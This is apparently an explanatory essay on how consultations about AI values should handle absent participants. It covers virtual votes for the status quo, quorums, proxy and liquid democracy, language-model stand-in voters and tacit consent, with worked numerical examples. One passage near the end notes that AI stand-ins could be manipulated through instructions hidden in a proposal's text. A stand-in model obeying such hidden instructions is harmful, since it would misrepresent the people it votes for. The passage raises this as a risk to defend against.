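In the 1,000-person example, 180 people agreed, 120 disagreed and 700 took no side. Without any assumptions about the 700, support could be anywhere from 18% to 88%. This range treats as unknown the views of the 100 people who answered but were unsure or said either outcome was fine, since some of them may lean one way. If the organiser takes them at their word and counts only agreement as support, the range is 18% to 78%.

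This range is too wide to show whether the principle has majority support, but it shows how much the headline figure of 60% depends on assumptions. An organiser could then calculate how much the 700 would have to differ from the people who took a side to change the conclusion that a majority supports the principle. The principle has a majority of all 1,000 if at least 321 of the 700, or about 46%, lean toward it. The conclusion therefore holds if the 700 are no more than about 14 points less favourable than those who took a side. Readers can judge whether a gap of that size is plausible more easily than they can judge whether the answers are missing at random.

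When few people are missing, the range of possible results may be narrow enough to show which option wins without any assumption about the missing people. Meir's example is a 20-point lead with at most 8% of people abstaining, where the leading option wins no matter who abstains. A follow-up can also narrow the range. If the organiser contacts 60 of the 600 absent people, and 45 answer, of whom 18 agree, the views of only about 15% of the population remain unknown. Support then lies between 36% and 51%, apart from sampling error.

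The range of satisfaction rates consistent with feedback-button clicks is usually too wide to be useful. In the version of Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation where unhappy users were up to ten times as likely to give feedback, 16.7% of the responses had feedback and 26% of that feedback was positive, so satisfaction could have been anywhere between 4% and 88%. Their method narrowed this to between 38% and 72%, but the narrower range depended on the response rates they had assumed.

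## Can weight be reserved for people who did not take part?

When support could be anywhere from 18% to 88%, an organiser may want to keep the current rules unless support for change is strong enough to outweigh some opposition among the absent. One way to do this is to add virtual votes, which nobody cast, to the status quo side. How many to add depends mostly on why the organiser thinks people are absent.

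### Virtual votes

Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, studied online votes with two problems. Many real people don't vote, and some of the votes come from fake or duplicate accounts, which researchers call sybils. Their mechanism adds virtual votes for the status quo equal to a fraction τ (tau) of the votes cast, then applies the usual rule. In a yes-or-no vote under majority rule, a proposal passes if:

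votes for > votes against + τ × all votes cast

In the example with 1,000 people, 180 agreed with the principle and 120 disagreed. The principle passes only if the organiser adds fewer than 60 virtual votes against it, which is less than 20% of the 300 decided votes. With τ at 10%, the principle passes 180 to 150. With τ at 20%, the vote ties at 180, which keeps the status quo.

Adding virtual votes has the same effect as assuming how the absent would vote. Sixty virtual votes give the same result as assuming that the 700 people who took no side would split 380 to 320 against the principle, which would make the total 500 to 500.

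The mechanism also gives opponents of change more influence than supporters. With τ at 20%, each person who votes for the principle adds one vote for it and 0.2 against it, a net gain of 0.8, while each person who votes against it adds 1.2 votes against it.

### Safety and liveness

Meir and colleagues judge a rule by two standards. A rule is safe if it never adopts a change that most real people, including those who don't vote, would reject. It is live if the real people who vote can always get a change they all want, even if every fake account votes against it. A rule must meet both standards, because one that never changed anything would be safe but not live.

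Let μ (mu) be the share of accounts that belong to absent real people, and σ (sigma) the share that are fake. The worst case for safety is that all the fake accounts vote for the change and all the absent people oppose it. The virtual votes then have to cancel out the fake votes and also stand in for the absent people:

τ ≥ (σ + μ) / (1 − μ)

The worst case for liveness is that the fake accounts all vote for the status quo. The real voters, if they all want the change, then have to outnumber the fake votes and the virtual votes combined:

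τ < (1 − 2σ − μ) / (1 − μ)

Some value of τ meets both conditions only if:

3σ + 2μ < 1

Suppose that of 1,000 accounts, 100 are fake, 300 belong to real people who don't vote, and 600 to real people who do. Safety requires 400 virtual votes against any change. If all 600 real voters want a change and the fake accounts oppose it, the change wins by 600 to 500. If the fake accounts support the change, it needs more than 450 real votes to pass, which is a majority of all 900 real people.

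Meir and colleagues also prove that no other rule can achieve both aims when 3σ + 2μ is 1 or more. A rule's result depends only on the votes, and the same votes can come from different situations. Suppose 200 of 1,000 accounts are fake, 200 real people are absent, and the count is 600 for a change and 200 against. If all 600 real voters support the change and the fake accounts oppose it, liveness requires the change to pass. But if the 600 votes in favour came from 400 real people and 200 fake accounts, and the 200 absent people are opposed, real opinion is split 400 to 400 and safety requires the status quo. The paper gives this combination, 20% fake and 20% absent, as one where its rule achieves both aims, but 3σ + 2μ is then exactly 1, which the proof rules out.

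Without fake accounts, the condition is that fewer than half the people are absent. The safe number of virtual votes equals the number of absent people, so the rule becomes an absolute majority.

The 1,000-person example is well outside this limit, because 700 people took no side. Full safety would require 700 virtual votes, so even a unanimous vote by the other 300 could not change anything. A smaller reserve protects people only partly. Under simple majority, 151 voters could adopt a principle that the other 849 people oppose. With τ at 20%, adoption would take 181 voters, and the other 819 people could still oppose the principle.

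Public consultations about AI are much further outside the limit. In Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 people answered on behalf of all American adults. A reserve large enough to guard against every opinion that non-participants might hold would therefore block every change.

### If absence is random

A much smaller reserve is enough if the real people who vote are a random sample of all the real people. The absent people then hold roughly the same views as the voters, and the virtual votes only have to cancel out the fake ones:

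τ ≥ σ / (1 − μ)

Both aims are now achievable if 3σ + μ < 1, that is, if fewer than a third of the votes cast are fake. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule can do better here either. In a finite group, safety is highly probable but not certain, because a random sample can be unrepresentative.

In the 1,000-person example, the principle would now pass as long as the organiser is confident that fewer than 60 of the 300 votes are fake. If 60 of the 180 supporters were fake, the real voters would be split 120 to 120.

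If there are no fake accounts, the safe reserve is therefore zero if absence is random and 700 votes if it could follow any pattern. The organiser can't tell from the votes which is true. Choosing a figure in between, such as 60, means judging how much the absent people are likely to differ from voters. A follow-up survey of some of the absent people would give that judgment a better basis.

### Supermajorities

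Many organisations already reserve weight for the status quo by requiring a supermajority. In a yes-or-no vote, adding virtual votes for the status quo equal to a fraction τ of the votes cast means requiring support from more than (1 + τ)/2 of the people who vote. A reserve of 20% is a 60% threshold, and a reserve of one third is a two-thirds threshold. Before the work on low turnout, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2018), in *Reality-aware Sybil-Resilent Voting*, studied how a group could protect its decisions from fake voters.

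A fixed supermajority does not become stricter when turnout falls. With τ at 20%, votes of 7 to 3 and 700 to 300 both pass. An organiser who wants a small turnout to have less power must raise τ as turnout falls.

The two methods can give different results when there are more than two options. Suppose people choose between two new principles, A and B, and the status quo. A gets 40 votes, all real, and B gets 60, of which 21 are fake. Real voters prefer A by 40 to 39, but B wins. Adding 30 virtual votes for the status quo doesn't stop B, which still has the most votes. Adding 60 would stop B, but then all 79 real voters together could not outvote the 60 virtual and 21 fake votes combined. A 65% threshold would work better. B would fall short with 60%, so the status quo would stay, but the 79 real voters could still adopt a principle if they all agreed on it.

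The condition for achieving both aims is the same whether people cast a single yes-or-no vote, vote on each principle separately, or choose a position on a scale and the median wins. Suppose a chatbot's caution setting is 3 out of 10, and nine people choose 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10. The median is 7. Adding four virtual votes for the current setting lowers it to 6, and adding eight lowers it to 4. Here the reserve makes the change smaller instead of blocking it, which may suit settings that a developer can adjust gradually.

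### Quorums and the incentive to stay at home

A quorum is a minimum level of participation. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) distinguishes between quorums that count everyone present and quorums that count only those who do not abstain. With a quorum of 35%, the 1,000-person consultation would meet the first kind, because 400 people answered, but not the second, because only 300 took a side.

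Quorums are a cruder protection than virtual votes. No amount of agreement is enough if turnout is below the minimum, and the absent people have no further effect once turnout reaches it. Quorums can also reward opponents for staying at home, as the table shows.

| Rule | Result with 180 for and 120 against | Result if 51 opponents stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Passes | Passes |
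| 20% virtual votes, or a 60% supermajority | Fails (180 to 180) | Passes (180 to about 119) |
| 35% turnout quorum, then simple majority | Passes (400 answers) | Fails (349 answers) |
| Approval quorum: at least 25% of everyone in favour | Fails (18%) | Fails (18%) |
| Absolute majority | Fails (18%) | Fails (18%) |

Under the turnout quorum, the opponents lose if they all vote and win if 51 of them stay away, which is called the quorum paradox. With virtual votes, staying away can only hurt the opponents' side, because each opponent who votes adds to the status quo's total.

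The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, gives a starker example. Suppose a proposal is subject to a 50% turnout quorum, and 48% of the electorate supports it, 5% opposes it and 47% intends to abstain. If the opponents vote, turnout is 53% and the proposal passes, but if they stay at home, turnout drops to 48% and it fails. The opponents also have a reason not to campaign, since a quiet campaign lowers turnout further. *Legitimacy of collective decisions* (2023) calls this tactic quorum-busting.

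In June 2025, Italian politicians openly used abstention to try to defeat five referendums, four on workers' rights and one on reducing the residence requirement for citizenship from ten years to five. The results would be binding only if more than half the electorate voted. Shelton (2025) reported in *Italy* that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, who opposed the measures, went to a polling station to declare that she would not vote and encouraged her supporters to boycott the ballot. Turnout was about 30%, so all five referendums failed, although 65% of those who voted on citizenship were in favour, as were more than 85% on each labour question.

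The 2025 boycott may not have defeated the will of the majority, since only about a quarter of the electorate voted yes on the labour questions and the measures might have lost if everyone had voted. An Italian referendum on the electoral system in April 1999 is a clearer case of the paradox. About 91% of valid votes were in favour, but turnout was 49.6%, some 207,000 voters short of the quorum. If slightly more opponents than that had voted no instead of staying home, the proposal would have passed with about 90% support.

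An approval quorum, which requires a minimum share of the whole electorate to vote yes, removes this incentive because no votes don't count towards the quorum. But it can also defeat a proposal that a large majority of voters support. In a Taiwanese referendum in August 2025, 74% of voters supported letting a nuclear power plant continue operating if the authorities confirmed that it was safe. The proposal failed because the 4.3 million yes votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate.

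The Venice Commission therefore recommends against both kinds of quorum in principle, but accepts approval quorums or qualified majorities for fundamental constitutional questions. A 2018 paper for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe suggests that the advice against quorums might also apply to supermajorities, but supports their aim of preventing major changes without careful reflection and broad support.

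A quorum can also be useful for reasons other than predicting absent people's views. Meir notes that low turnout, even among a perfectly representative group, may be a sign of distrust and may deepen it. If turnout falls short of the quorum, an organiser could extend the consultation and find out why people stayed away, without counting the shortfall as a vote for the status quo. Opponents who stayed at home would then only delay the decision.

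### Why should the status quo get the votes?

The most obvious objection to virtual votes is that they favour whoever wrote the current rules. If a company writes its model's values alone and later asks the public about changing them, virtual votes count people who never saw the company's text as supporting it. If the reserve grows with the share of absent people, the company can also protect its text by advertising the consultation badly.

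Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, defend a special place for the status quo. They argue that if people can choose only among new proposals, whoever organises the vote has already vetoed keeping things as they are. One of their examples, from earlier work by Richelson, has nine voters, three new options (A, B and C) and the status quo, S:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
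|---|---|
| 4 | C, S, A, B |
| 3 | A, S, B, C |
| 2 | B, S, C, A |

C has the most first-place votes, but five of the nine voters prefer the status quo (S) to C. A ballot without S would not show this.

This is a good argument for including the status quo as an option, but not for giving it extra votes. Shapiro and Talmon also quote the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that the status quo has "a built-in edge over all alternative proposals". Arrow presented this as an empirical observation, and an existing advantage could equally be a reason not to add another.

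The better argument for extra votes is that wrongly adopting a change may be worse than wrongly delaying it if people have built their plans around the current rule or the change would be hard to undo. This could justify a reserve for a rule about medical emergencies, but is less convincing for a chatbot's tone, which a developer can change back within days.

An organiser could also give the status quo virtual votes only after it has won a public vote. A company's first draft would then compete with the alternatives on equal terms, and only rules the public had already adopted would be protected against small turnouts.

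A related objection is that a new AI system may have no neutral status quo. Shapiro and Talmon address a similar problem, arguing that when a country writes its first democratic constitution, voters should be able to choose no constitution, and the drafters can then come back with a better proposal. But "no principle" is not a neutral option for a model, because a model without a particular principle will still answer questions on the subject, and its answers will depend on training that the developer controlled. "No release for this use" is closer to a null option, and it would let people answer the question that Bachmann and colleagues put first, whether anyone should build the system for that use. However, virtual votes for that option would count against people who would benefit from the system.

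In Collective Constitutional AI, the public's statements competed only with one another for places on the list, and Anthropic's existing constitution received no votes, virtual or real. In OpenAI's collective alignment project, the existing Model Spec stayed in force unless the company decided to adopt a proposed change. That also favours the status quo, but the company decides how strongly. With a published value of τ, participants would know in advance how much support a change needed.

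### Giving the weight to nobody in particular

The organiser could avoid favouring the status quo by dividing the missing votes equally among the options. Like the half votes for people who answer "unsure", equal shares never change the winner under simple majority, so they give the absent people no protection. In the 1,000-person example, the principle would still pass, by 530 to 470.

In a lottery, the organiser would draw one of the 1,000 names at random, follow that person's vote if she took a side, and flip a coin if she did not. The principle would have a 53% chance of adoption, made up of 18% from its supporters and 35% from the coin. This treats both options alike and gives the author of the current rules no advantage. But the principle would have a 47% chance of rejection, mainly because of the coin flips, even though most of the people who took a side preferred it. When a silent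 person's name is drawn, the organiser could instead contact her and ask which option she prefers.

### Holding weight for later voters

Some people who have not voted yet will do so if the vote stays open. An organiser can hold weight for them by requiring a large lead for an early decision and a smaller one as the deadline approaches. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026) works out how large that lead should be when waiting has a downside.

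In their model, votes arrive over time, and when people vote is unrelated to what they think. Each day, the organiser either adopts the leading option or waits for more votes. The best rule is to stop once the lead reaches a threshold that depends on turnout and the time left. At first, the required lead grows as more people vote, because a lead of 10 is weaker evidence among 200 votes than among 20. Later it shrinks, because too few people remain to overturn the result, until any lead is enough at the deadline.

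The strength of the evidence at any point is approximately:

(lead² ÷ votes cast) × (population ÷ people who have not voted)

The square root of this number is the leading option's lead in standard errors. With 180 votes to 120 in a population of 1,000, the formula gives 12 × 1.43, or about 17, and the square root is 4.1. The chance that the majority of all 1,000 people opposes the principle is then less than 1 in 10,000. With 153 votes to 147, the chance would be about one in three. If the people who have voted resemble those who have not, waiting for more votes would be worthwhile in the close case but almost pointless in the other.

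The rule explains why a group might want both a quorum and a supermajority, since the same lead can be convincing at one turnout and not at another. It also avoids setting a single minimum turnout for every vote, because a narrow lead needs a higher turnout to be decisive than a large one does.

Polkadot, a blockchain network whose members vote on software changes and spending, already uses falling thresholds. A proposal can pass early if both its share of the vote and its turnout are high enough. Over 28 days, the required share falls to a simple majority and the required turnout to zero. Bhatt and colleagues collected the records of 1,824 referendums and kept the 952 suitable for their analysis. They used the older half to set up their own rule and tested it on the newer half. With an error tolerance of 2%, their rule would have decided the typical referendum on day 11, 15 days sooner than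 the existing system, when about 60% of the eventual voters had voted. Its result differed from the existing system's outcome at the deadline in fewer than 2% of cases.

In these results, early votes on Polkadot predicted the final count well, but they don't show what people who never voted wanted, because the final count leaves those people out too. Falling thresholds protect people who vote late, but by the deadline they reserve no weight for anyone who still hasn't voted.

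Some people may form a view on an AI's values only after using the system for a while. A developer could adopt a principle for six months and then hold a second vote, in which the principle gets no virtual votes. People who missed the first vote, or had no opinion at the time, could then overturn the result as easily as the earlier voters produced it.

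## May a delegate or a language model answer for the absent?

Virtual votes and quorums protect absent people without anyone learning what they think. An organiser could instead find a substitute to answer for each absent person, either another participant or a language model that predicts her answer. Substitutes can bring the result closer to that of a full vote, but in some experiments leaving the absent people out worked better.

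### Voting by proxy

In proxy voting, people who do not vote hand their votes to people who do. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) shows when this helps, assuming each absent person picks the active voter whose view is closest to her own.

Suppose a chatbot's caution setting runs from 0 to 10, and people's preferred settings are spread evenly over that range, so the population's median is 5. Only three people vote, and the median vote wins.

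| | Voter at 4 | Voter at 8 | Voter at 9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight without proxies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Weight with proxies | 60% | 25% | 15% | 4 |

The voter at 4 is the nearest voter to everyone below 6, which is 60% of the population. Proxies reduce the distance between the result and the population's median from 3 points to 1.

Under the median rule, proxies never make the result worse in this sense, even if the active voters are unrepresentative, as they are here. The active voter nearest the population's median always wins, because everyone above the median follows that voter or someone higher, and everyone below it follows that voter or someone lower. If the result is the mean vote instead, proxies improved it on average in the cases Cohensius and colleagues studied, but they can make it worse in particular cases.

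When people vote on many yes-or-no questions at once, most absent voters may follow the active voter who agrees with the majority most often, and that proxy then decides everything. In real data on French elections, sushi and university courses, the voting weight was spread over several fairly typical voters. Proxies improved the results there, except with very small samples in the French data.

Delegates may also have a reason to misstate their views. If the voter at 8 claims to be at 5.5, she attracts enough followers to move the result from 4 to 5.5, which she prefers. In this example, the lie also brings the result closer to the population's median. Bielous and Meir (2023), in *Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line*, prove that under the median rule delegates can gain by misreporting but followers cannot, and that there is a limit to how far delegates can move the result.

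### Delegates who differ from their followers

These results depend on people finding a delegate who shares their opinion. In *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, Li and Pournaras (2026) simulated what happens if people instead look for someone of similar age, district and political leaning. They used a 2023 vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents distributed points among projects competing for 50,000 francs. From 222 voters who had also answered surveys, they removed the half with the least expertise, by their own measure, and compared the new result with the original.

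| What the less expert half did | Agreement with the full vote |
|---|---|
| Abstained | 84.7% |
| Delegated to experts who voted their own views | 82.5% |
| Delegated to experts who cast their followers' average ballot | 90.8% |

A free clothes exchange and a boules project lost their funding when half the voters abstained, because 64% of their points had come from that half. Experts who voted their own views rarely restored funding to either project. These experts were on average about ten years older than their followers and gave the two projects few points.

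The average ballot restored both projects in every simulation. But a delegate can cast that ballot only if she knows what her followers want, which Li and Pournaras assume in their model. If she does know, the organiser could count the followers' own ballots instead.

Delegation can also lose many votes at once if a popular delegate doesn't vote. In simulations with data from 20 other budgeting votes, 26% of all votes were lost when the most popular 30% of delegates didn't vote and each follower had named only one delegate. The loss fell to 3% when followers had also named backups and filled in a ballot of their own as a last resort. However, filling in that ballot takes most of the effort of voting.

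### When too many people delegate

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that stakeholders in an AI system might delegate their right to give feedback, and that their delegates might delegate it again. This arrangement is called liquid democracy. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment suggesting that people would delegate too often.

Their participants voted on which of two boxes held a prize. Each received a hint, which was right 70% of the time for experts and between 50% and 70% of the time for everyone else. People knew how reliable their own hint was. For a group of five with one expert, theory predicts these results:

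| How many of the four non-experts delegate | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| About 22% on average, those with the weakest hints | 73.1% |
| All | 70.0% |

A little delegation helps because it removes the least reliable information, but too much wastes useful information, until the group is no better than its one expert. The participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as was optimal in theory. When they could abstain instead, they did so about as often as was optimal.

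The methods usually gave the same result, and the differences between them in the raw data could be due to chance. Mooers and colleagues therefore used the data to simulate many more votes and looked at the cases where the methods disagreed. Voting by everyone was right more than two-thirds of the time when it disagreed with delegation, but only slightly more than a third of the time when it disagreed with abstention. In a second experiment, in which people judged the direction of moving dots, delegation again came last.

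These tasks had correct answers, but questions about an AI system's values often do not. An expert on chatbots may know how a principle will work in practice, but this does not make her a better judge of what her followers care about.

### The square-root rule

Meir proposes to limit popular delegates by giving each one a weight equal to the square root of the number of followers:

| Delegates | Total followers | Weight if each follower counts as 1 | Weight under the square-root rule |
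|---|---|---|---|
| One with 25 followers | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Two with 12 followers each | 24 | 24 | 6.9 |

A delegate needs four times as many followers to double her weight. Each follower contributes an average of 0.20 to the weight of the delegate with more followers and 0.29 to that of a delegate with fewer. Meir wants to let people choose how much effort to make. Following a celebrity is easy but has little effect, so someone who wants more influence has a reason to research a lesser-known delegate or vote directly.

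The rule also rewards splitting. If the 25 followers divided evenly among five delegates with identical views, their total weight would rise from 5 to 11.2. The rule penalises groups that prefer to speak through one representative. If 100 deaf users all trust the same organisation, its weight is 10, so 11 people who vote directly can outvote it. People who find a consultation hard to use may be the most likely to rely on such an organisation.

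### Language models as stand-ins

A language model can produce a ballot for anyone whose characteristics are on file, whereas a human delegate has to be willing to serve. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested this with the Aarau vote, a survey held before that vote, and data on the US elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. It gave models a description of each voter, including age, education and political views, and asked for that person's vote. In Aarau, the description also included the kinds of project the person favoured. The models, all now old, were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3 8B.

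| Vote | Options | Average match with the individual's choices |
|---|---|---|
| US elections | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 28.0% |
| Aarau vote | 33 | 5.7% |

The match is the share of a person's pairwise preferences that the model reproduced. A small neural network trained on the voters' data did slightly better than the language models.

The researchers needed to know how the absent people would have voted, so their "abstainers" were people who had voted. They used survey answers to pick out voters with low digital skills, low political engagement or low trust in institutions, then removed those voters' ballots and replaced some or all of them with ballots generated by a model. Real abstainers may differ from voters who gave the same survey answers.

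The researchers measured recovery as the share of lost agreement that the stand-ins restored. If abstention lowers agreement with the full vote to 80% and stand-ins raise it to 90%, they recover half of the loss. Under Aarau's voting rule, equal shares, stand-ins for 94 of 126 people with low engagement recovered up to 50% more than stand-ins for randomly chosen people. The advantage was about 40% for people with low digital skills and 25% for people with low trust. These percentages are relative to the random stand-ins, and the difference in projects was small. Representing likely abstainers instead of random voters corrected an average of 0.71 more projects under equal shares and 0.47 more under the usual "greedy" rule, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out.

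Equal shares was more robust because it gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it out of their parts. Cheap projects therefore need few supporters and tend to win even if many ballots are missing or wrong. With 80% of voters absent, 84% of the winners kept their funding. Under the greedy rule, one expensive project can displace several others. Equal shares also funds more projects, which raises its agreement scores, but it still had an advantage when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

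This stability makes the result weaker evidence that the stand-ins predict votes well. If most projects win regardless of how people vote, the accuracy of the predictions has little effect on the outcome. A yes-or-no vote on a principle for an AI system lacks this stability, so bad predictions could change the outcome.

### Right totals, wrong people

A model can predict a group's total correctly and still misrepresent its members. Suppose 60% of absent people agree with a principle, and a model assigns "agree" to a random 60% of them. The total is right, but only 52% of the individuals are assigned the answer they would have given (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) points out that studies of simulated respondents have mostly compared distributions of answers rather than individual answers.

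The opposite mistake is to give each absent person the most likely answer for someone like them. In the 1,000-person consultation, 180 people agreed, 120 disagreed and 600 never answered. If 54% of the absent people are opposed, a full vote would be 456 to 444 in favour. A model that predicts "disagree" for every absent person would make it 720 to 180 against. The organiser can avoid this by counting each absent person as 46% of a vote in favour and 54% of a vote against. But this only estimates the group's opinion, much as weighting by age does, and doesn't count any absent person's individual view.

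Errors also fall unevenly across groups, partly because models lean toward the views of younger, Western people. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* cites evidence that simulated members of minorities also tend to be caricatures. In Singapore, an earlier study cited in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found simulated answers more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) warns that replacing human respondents with simulations could reinforce stereotypes. If the people missing from a consultation mostly belong to the groups that models predict worst, high average accuracy is weak evidence that the stand-ins would answer accurately for them. Models' survey answers can also change with the order and labels of the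 options, according to research cited in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026).

Giving an AI delegate more information about a person does not necessarily make its answers more distinctive. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents interview their users, store what they learn and then join debates on the users' behalf. Opinions that the agents wrote without consulting the user resembled one another more (0.745, where 1 means identical) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer user profiles did not produce more distinctive opinions.

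Low and colleagues think the model's own leanings may be replacing the agent's information about its user. However, only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already have more unusual views. Similar opinions are also not necessarily wrong.

### Predicting votes from other votes

Some platforms predict a person's votes from her other votes, without any description of her. Community Notes, the system on X in which users add context to misleading posts, uses a formula of this kind:

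predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

Nobody tells the software anyone's position. It searches for the numbers that best reproduce the ratings people have given, and positions usually end up reflecting the main political divide. Statisticians call such hidden quantities latent factors. Suppose the overall average is 0.4 and all raters are equally lenient:

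| | Note 1: helpfulness 0.3, slant 0 | Note 2: helpfulness 0, slant 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater at position +0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rater at position −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average if 90 raters are at +0.5 and 10 at −0.5 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The averages are close because most raters come from one side. The helpfulness scores are far apart, and X uses these to decide which notes to show, so a large turnout on one side is not enough for a note to appear. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) use the term "bridging hypothesis" for the assumption that bridging statements represent the whole group.

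The formula can estimate how a participant would have voted on a statement she didn't see. It can't do this for someone who has never voted, because there are no votes from which to calculate her position. It also reflects only the divisions that matter to the people who take part. If those divisions are mostly political, the formula will predict a religious woman's view on prayer from the votes of people who share her politics.

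### Simulated collective decisions

Conitzer and colleagues propose a way to include people who have given no feedback at all. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on real evaluators' feedback to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a given response.
2. Draw up a large set of imaginary evaluators whose characteristics match those of the stakeholders.
3. Predict each one's rating of every candidate response.
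4. Apply a voting rule to the predicted ratings.

Developers could train the AI system on the winning responses. More radically, the system could hold a new simulated vote each time a user sends it a prompt and return the winning response.

Suppose 80% of a company's evaluators are young, but only half of its stakeholders are. The model predicts that young people would rate reply A at 8 and reply B at 6, while older people would rate A at 3 and B at 6. On average, A beats B by 7 to 6 among the evaluators but loses by 5.5 to 6 among the simulated stakeholders. An ordinary reward model would have learned to prefer A without revealing that this preference depended on who was hired.

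Conitzer and colleagues expect the predictions to work only for evaluators, prompts and responses like those in the training data. If older people who work as evaluators differ from those who don't, the simulated vote will repeat the sample's error on a larger scale. But simulating the vote makes the voting rule and the mix of stakeholders explicit, so outsiders can dispute them.

### Prediction and permission

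The argument for stand-ins is that absent people are often ignored without them. When half of Aarau's voters were missing, the projects they cared about most lost their funding, and a model can fill in thousands of ballots at little cost. Majumdar and colleagues intend stand-ins for people who want to take part but face obstacles. They do not advocate replacing voters, and they exclude people who abstain deliberately, although deliberate abstainers and people who face obstacles leave the same empty row in the data.

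A person who names a proxy has authorised someone to act for her, and she can choose someone else next time. A prediction of her answer gives nobody that authority, even if it is accurate. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes AI representatives that vote as the person would from those that vote in her long-term interest. The second kind is harder to check, because a disagreement with her may be an error or may be what its designers intended.

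Revel and Pénigaud reject binding uses of predicted opinion for a different reason. People's preferences depend partly on how and when someone asks, so there may be no settled view for the model to find. They would instead use the predictions to help a group understand itself. Meir, who worries more about engagement, thinks machine delegation might suit the settings of a recommendation system or a car's safety module, but not budgets, education policy or elections, where taking part has value in itself. By that standard, a machine delegate might help choose a chatbot's default reply length, but people would need to vote on the principles in its constitution themselves.

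Another risk, Li and Pournaras note, is that if thousands of people rely on the same model, one fault affects all their votes. Someone could try to exploit this deliberately, for example by hiding instructions in a proposal's text. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis that tests personal stand-ins with data from Brazil, also examines how vulnerable they are to attack.

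An organiser can use predictions without counting them as votes. If the result is the same with and without the predicted answers, the absent people are less likely to affect it. If the result changes, the organiser knows which groups to contact first. A follow-up survey can measure the model's error. Suppose the model predicts that 50% of all 600 absent people agree, and that 48% agree in a random sample of 60 of them. If the organiser reaches those 60 and 40% agree, the model was 8 points too high for the sample. Subtracting those 8 points from 50% gives a better estimate for all 600, which is 42%.

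Another option is to let people inspect and overrule their stand-ins. On Habermolt, users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and the result updates. An agent is also supposed to stay out of debates where it knows too little about its user. Since most users would never check, the platform sends each user a weekly email about the agent's action that seems most likely to misrepresent them.

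This helps people who read the email. Those who were too busy to answer the consultation will probably ignore the email too, and their stand-in's vote will count anyway. Meir would rather use learned preferences to help people vote than to vote for them. For instance, a model could draft a ballot that would count only once the person confirmed it.

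## Does silence amount to consent?

An organiser who drafts a ballot for an absent person can either count it only after she confirms it or count it unless she objects. The second option treats her silence as permission. Philosophers have argued for centuries about when silence counts as permission, mostly in connection with governments, and some have set conditions that few consultations could meet.

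### Locke's highway and Simmons's board meeting

Locke argued in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that only a person's own consent can place him under a government. Few people give that consent in words, but Locke held that they also consent tacitly by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or just travelling on its highways.

Even Locke's theory of tacit consent would give little support to the claim that everyone who uses a company's chatbot consents to the company's values. Locke thought that a visitor to a country has to obey its laws only while she stays, and that only an express promise makes her a member of the society. By analogy, a user might have to follow the company's terms while she uses the chatbot, but the company could not count her as a supporter of its principles.

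The argument also fails for people who never chose to use the system, such as job applicants whose applications it sorts. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, quotes David Hume's example of a man carried onto a ship while asleep. The man does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board when the only way off is to jump into the sea.

Simmons accepts that silence can sometimes be consent. In his example, the chairman of a company board proposes moving the next meeting to Tuesday, with mandatory attendance, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The board members have consented as fully as if they had said "aye", because they knew what their silence would mean. Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count as consent, and an AI consultation can fail to meet them.

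| Condition | How an AI consultation can fail it |
|---|---|
| She knows that someone is asking for her consent | She never saw the invitation, or took it for market research |
| She has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how | The software never showed her the statement |
| She knows when that period ends | The developer keeps revising the principles after the survey closes |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | She would have to read 84 pages in a foreign language |
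| Objecting would not do her serious harm | Her employer runs the survey and could dismiss her |

Silence can count as consent even when objecting takes some effort. Simmons thinks the board members' silence would still count if they were merely nervous about speaking to the chairman.

The board members also knew which proposal their silence would support. In the example of 1,000 people, 180 agreed with a principle, 120 disagreed and 600 never answered. Counting silence as consent to the new principle gives 780 people (78%) in favour, while counting it as consent to the existing rules gives 720 people (72%) against the change. An organiser who decides after the vote what silence meant can get either result.

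A small organisation could meet all five conditions by sending each member the text of one change, checking that she had read it, accepting objections for 30 days and promising not to penalise objectors. A member's silence would then be consent, but it would bind only her, just as each board member accepted a duty to attend on Tuesday but could not accept it for a colleague. A chatbot's principles also affect the people who object to them, so the organiser would need a further argument, such as the case for majority rule, to justify overriding the objectors.

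The political theorist John Plamenatz held that people give a government "indirect consent" by voting or by abstaining. Simmons replies that many people vote without meaning to authorise anything. He also distinguishes approval, which is an attitude, from consent, which is an act.

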